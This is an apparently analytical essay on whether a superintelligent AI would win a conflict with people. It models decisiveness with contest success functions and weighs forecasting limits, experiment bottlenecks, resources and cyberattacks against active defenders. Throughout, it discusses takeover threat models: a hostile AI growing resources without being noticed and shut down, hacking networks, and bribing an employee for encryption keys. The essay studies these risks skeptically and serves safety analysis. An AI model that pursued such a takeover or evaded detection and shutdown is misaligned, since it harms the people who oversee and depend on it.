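There is good evidence that the ceiling on thinking speed is high. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. The book's website allows a thousand transistor operations, one after another, for each time a neuron fires. That gives

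$$\frac{10^9}{10^3 \times 10^2} = 10^4,$$

so a machine could do the work of human thought about 10,000 times faster. The calculation is about what physics permits, and doesn't predict how fast any particular AI will think.

People probably haven't reached the limit on the quality of thought either. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* lists several constraints on the human brain, such as the width of the birth canal, the energy neurons use and the speed of their signals. None of these has anything to do with how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits ran out at exactly the level human biology reached.

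He also cites a long-running study of exceptionally able young Americans. About 1% of the general population hold a patent, compared with 3.8% of the lowest quarter of the top 1% in ability, 7.5% of the highest quarter, and 19% of a group chosen for ability at the one-in-10,000 level. The benefits of ability don't seem to level off within the human range, at least for inventing. But people earn patents by doing intellectual work well, so we can infer little from them about how much the same ability would help someone win a war.

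### How decisive an advantage is

An advantage matters more in some contests than in others. Economists describe this with a *contest success function*, which turns the strengths of two sides into their chances of winning. If the strengths are $x$ and $y$, a common version gives the first side a chance of

$$\frac{x^m}{x^m + y^m}.$$

The exponent $m$ measures how decisive an advantage is. The ratio of the two sides' chances of winning is $(x/y)^m$, so relative strength makes no difference when $m$ is zero, and the stronger side nearly always wins when $m$ is large.

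| $m$ | Chance with twice the strength | With 10 times | With 1,000 times | Advantage needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 56% | 67% | $9 \times 10^{19}$ times |
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% | 97% | 9,801 times |
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 99.9% | 99 times |
| 2 | 80% | 99% | 99.9999% | 10 times |

If $m$ is above zero and $x$ grows without limit while $y$ stays the same, the first side will eventually win almost every time. How large an advantage it needs depends on $m$, which is a property of the contest and not of either side. At $m = 2$, a tenfold advantage gives the stronger side a 99% chance of winning. At $m = 0.1$, even a thousandfold advantage leaves the weaker side a one-in-three chance. Someone can therefore accept that intelligence has no upper limit and still doubt that a superintelligence would reliably win.

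We can roughly estimate $m$ from games if we treat computing power as strength. In chess, Thompson and colleagues' 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power give an $m$ of $242/400$, or about 0.6. In Go, the 150–250 points per doubling that KataGo's developers estimate give an $m$ between about 1.2 and 2.1. Ten times the computing power would then produce an average score of about 80% in chess and 95–99% in Go. The comparison is loose because the chess figure covers six decades of different programs and the Go figure only one program, but the same advantage can clearly help much more in one game than in another.

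These estimates also depend on the scale. If we measured strength by the square of computing power, every $m$ would halve and every prediction would stay the same. We therefore can't predict anything about a conflict from a phrase like "100 times smarter than a human" until someone specifies how to measure intelligence and what $m$ is on that scale.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

The choice of scale can determine whether an ability seems to have a ceiling. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* while studying whether cheap AI models will catch up with expensive ones. Better chips and algorithms help every developer, but the richest developers also increase their spending exponentially. The effective computing power of a cheap model therefore grows as $a^t C_0$ and that of a leading model as $b^t C_0$, where $b > a > 1$.

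They call a measure of performance $P$ *meek* if the gap between the two eventually disappears:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0.$$

A measure is *mighty* if the gap doesn't disappear. Any measure that rises with computing power and has an upper bound is meek, because both models approach the same maximum. A measure without a bound is usually mighty. The exception is one that grows more slowly than $\log \log C$, where $C$ is computing power. The logarithm of $b^t C_0$ is close to $t \log b$ when $t$ is large, so the ratio between the two models' logarithms approaches $\log b / \log a$. Taking logarithms again shows that the gap in $\log \log C$ approaches a constant, which makes $\log \log C$ the borderline case.

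Bounded and unbounded measures can describe the same ability. Suppose an AI system fails at each step of a task with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the other steps. The longest task it can finish half the time has

$$n = \frac{\log 0.5}{\log(1 - \epsilon)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\epsilon}$$

steps. If its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, its success on a single step rises from 99% to 99.9%, which looks like a tiny gain near a ceiling. But the length of task it can finish half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Someone who needs single steps done correctly will hardly notice the improvement, while someone who needs long projects finished will find the system ten times as useful.

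Such improvements may require far more computing power. Fogelson and colleagues use a simplified model in which each word or word fragment has an independent chance of error, and estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, cutting it to a tenth would take about three million times as much, though part of that increase would come from better algorithms.

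Contests have both kinds of measure too. Suppose one chess engine is 1,000 times as strong as the human champion and another is 10,000 times as strong, with $m = 1$. The champion loses 99.9% of games to the first engine and 99.99% to the second, so the difference hardly matters to him. But when the engines play each other, the second wins 91% of games. (This ignores draws, which would shrink the gap.) As Fogelson and colleagues point out, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so further progress makes no practical difference against people. It still matters against rivals that are also improving.

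An ability can therefore have no upper bound even if the results that matter have a ceiling. If $m$ is high, a moderately superhuman AI might already win almost every contest with unaided people, and more intelligence would add little. If $m$ is low, it might need an enormous lead to do the same. Fogelson and colleagues' theorems don't establish which case describes a real conflict, because they classify measures and don't estimate how decisive an advantage would be.

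### Acting without long forecasts

One reason to expect a low $m$ is that people act under great uncertainty. A general's best and second-best plans may produce similar results, because weather, delays and the enemy's mistakes affect the outcome more than the choice between the two plans does. Generals also prefer plans with a wide margin for error, which gives up some of the benefit of precise planning. A cleverer planner would then do better on average over many conflicts, but might easily lose a single decisive one.

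The usual reply is that a single conflict contains many decisions, and repetition favours the more skilled side, as it does in poker. A side that wins 60% of independent contests has odds of 1.5 to 1 in one contest but about 49 to 1 in a best-of-101 series. Playing the series has the same effect as making $m$ almost ten times larger. The reply fails if one early defeat ends the conflict, for example because the other side finds the AI and shuts it down.

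The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, objects more generally that errors accumulate as a forecast extends further ahead, and that beyond some point more computing power doesn't help because "uncertainty dominates". He concludes that this limits how well any mind can make decisions.

Sotala accepts that no single plan could cover every possibility, but he argues that skilled people don't rely on one. A firefighter, for example, recognises a type of fire rather than comparing every option. She expects certain things to happen and changes her mind when they don't. An AI could likewise respond to events as they happened, faster and better than its opponents. It could steer through an unpredictable situation much as a controller steadies a chaotic machine.

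Skill can still help when outcomes are uncertain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein called poker and warfare "highly valid and substantially uncertain", meaning that good decisions in such fields reliably improve the chances of success but don't guarantee it. Better knowledge can also make a field more predictable. For example, weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

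Sotala gives an example from Poland's change from socialism to a market economy. A professor predicted the economy's path fairly accurately using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. He expected unemployment to rise from under 1% to perhaps 10% as the government closed unproductive businesses. Unemployment rose more slowly, probably because the government was more cautious than it had promised. He could have added the government's caution to his next forecast, and an AI could track far more factors than the three or so people usually manage. But the professor discovered the missing factor only by watching what happened.

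That example also points to a weakness in Sotala's reply. Kahneman and Klein thought that people develop reliable intuition only through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An AI could get such practice at writing software or predicting what people will say, but not at taking over the world, which it would have to do for the first time. Its opponents would be inexperienced too, so the lack of practice makes the result harder to predict without clearly favouring either side.

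Sotala concluded in an early draft that the limits of prediction hardly restrict what AI could do, and that an AI might become a dominant actor within days or weeks. In the abstract of the version he revised for a physics journal, he claims only that the limits are real and that AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence. His evidence supports this milder claim much better. It shows that an AI could adapt without long forecasts, but not that adapting well would be enough to win.

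### Experiments, time and materials

Faster thought doesn't make cells grow or concrete set faster. A one-day experiment would seem to last 27 years to a mind that runs 10,000 times faster than a human's. Suppose a weapon takes people ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six of experiments and construction. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years, so it would develop the weapon only 1.7 times as fast.

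A better thinker might also choose experiments better and so need fewer of them. If a third of them were enough, and construction shrank in the same proportion, the project would take two years. How many experiments it could skip depends on the subject. Sotala thinks that physics would probably require new experiments, but that an AI could master mathematics and software security largely without them. It could also learn about people from the huge number of conversations on the internet. Chess players learn similarly, by predicting a grandmaster's moves in a published game and then checking their predictions. An AI could start with the fields it could learn fastest, which is a version of the fourth premise.

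An AI could learn from old records how people usually respond to a stranger's request, but not how they would respond once they knew that a hostile AI was contacting them. Even after learning everything it could from records, it would still need factories, electricity and people to do physical work. It might buy or steal what it needed, or persuade people to provide it, but each step would take time and give someone a chance to notice.

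### Rivals and resources

The contest success function depends only on the ratio of the two strengths, so an AI's chance of winning stays the same if its opponents improve by the same factor, as when its strength grows from 10 to 1,000 while theirs grows from 1 to 100. The opponents' strength, $y$, should be that of people using the best AI tools they can trust. Narayanan and Kapoor insist on that comparison in forecasting, and it makes equally good sense here.

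This objection is strong if many AI systems are about equally capable and most of them side with people. It is much weaker if the most capable system is hostile or the others can't be trusted. Fogelson and colleagues explain that if defenders can combine the efforts of many friendly systems, having more of them makes everyone safer, but if a single hostile system can cause a catastrophe, having more systems raises the chance that one of them will.

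Strength also depends on resources. In a simple model, each side's strength is its ability multiplied by its resources. An AI with ten times its opponents' ability and a hundredth of their resources then has a tenth of their strength. Its chance of winning is 24% at $m = 0.5$, 9% at $m = 1$ and 1% at $m = 2$. A high $m$ therefore helps the more able side only if its ability outweighs its lack of resources. If real conflict is very decisive, that is also a reason to expect a clever but poorly equipped AI to lose.

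Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that intelligence can be used to acquire resources. They argue on the book's website that even small advantages can compound extremely quickly. Whether they do depends on the growth rates. If the AI starts with 1% of its opponents' resources and grows by 20% a year while they grow by 10%, it needs about 53 years to catch up. If it instead doubles its resources every year, it needs fewer than eight. With ten times their ability, it would match their total strength earlier, after about 26 years in the slow case and four in the fast one. An AI that starts small therefore has to grow much faster than everyone else without provoking them to stop it while it is still weaker.

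### Cyberattacks and defenders

An AI would face fewer of these obstacles in hacking than in any other form of conflict. Hacking needs little physical equipment, the results of an attempt are usually clear within seconds, and an AI can practise on copies of real software. Researchers can measure this skill on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that an AI tries to break into through a long series of steps.

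The results of such a test depend heavily on whether anyone is defending the network. Consider an attack with 30 steps and two AI systems, one that succeeds on 50% of its attempts at each step and one that succeeds on 90%. If nobody is watching and the systems have unlimited time, both can keep trying until they finish. Now suppose a defender notices one in ten failed attempts and ends the attack. The chance of completing a step before that happens is

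$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.909$$

for the weaker system and about 0.989 for the stronger one. Over 30 steps, the weaker system succeeds 6% of the time ($0.909^{30}$) and the stronger one 72%.

A range without active defenders therefore makes both systems look more dangerous than they would be against a guarded network, and it can hide a large difference between them. If AI systems complete more steps on such a range each year, that is evidence that more capable systems are better at attacking, but it doesn't show how often they would beat active defenders.

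Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some harmful abilities, such as reproducing a software flaw reliably, have a threshold beyond which further improvement may add little. Other measures, such as how many targets a system can attack, how fast it works and how well it adapts to active defenders, may be unbounded or depend on the opponent. Defence also draws on different skills, such as detecting intruders and writing repairs, so progress in AI could favour either side.

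### Whether software flaws run out

If defenders could find and repair every flaw, skill at hacking would have a ceiling. They might manage this because any fixed program has a finite number of flaws, and each good repair leaves one fewer. Defenders can also search their own code for flaws before they release it, so an attacker with the same tools might find none left.

The case against is that programs don't stay fixed. Suppose programmers add $a$ flaws a year, and each flaw lasts $T$ years on average before someone repairs it. The number of flaws settles at

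$$N = aT.$$

With 100 new flaws a year, each lasting two years on average, the program has about 200 at any time. If AI tools cut that average life to a fifth of a year, about 20 remain. Faster repair alone never brings the average number to zero. But if the tools also stop 99 of every 100 new flaws before release, the average falls to 0.2, and the program has no flaws about 82% of the time (assuming new flaws appear at random). Defenders could come close to eliminating flaws in one carefully maintained program, but an organisation with a thousand such programs would still have about 200, and an attacker may need only one of them.

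Attempts to repair KataGo suggest another difficulty, since training it against one form of the ring attack didn't reliably protect it against the next. Ordinary software is easier to repair in one respect, because programmers can read the code and sometimes prove mathematically that it meets its specification. But such a proof covers only what the specification describes, so it might not cover a chip that leaks information through its power use, the kind of overlooked option that Yudkowsky's argument relies on.

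Even a superintelligence may be unable to break some defences in practice. With the best modern encryption, there may be no feasible way to recover a message without the key. But an attacker could still look for a mistake in the program that uses the encryption, or pay an employee for the key.
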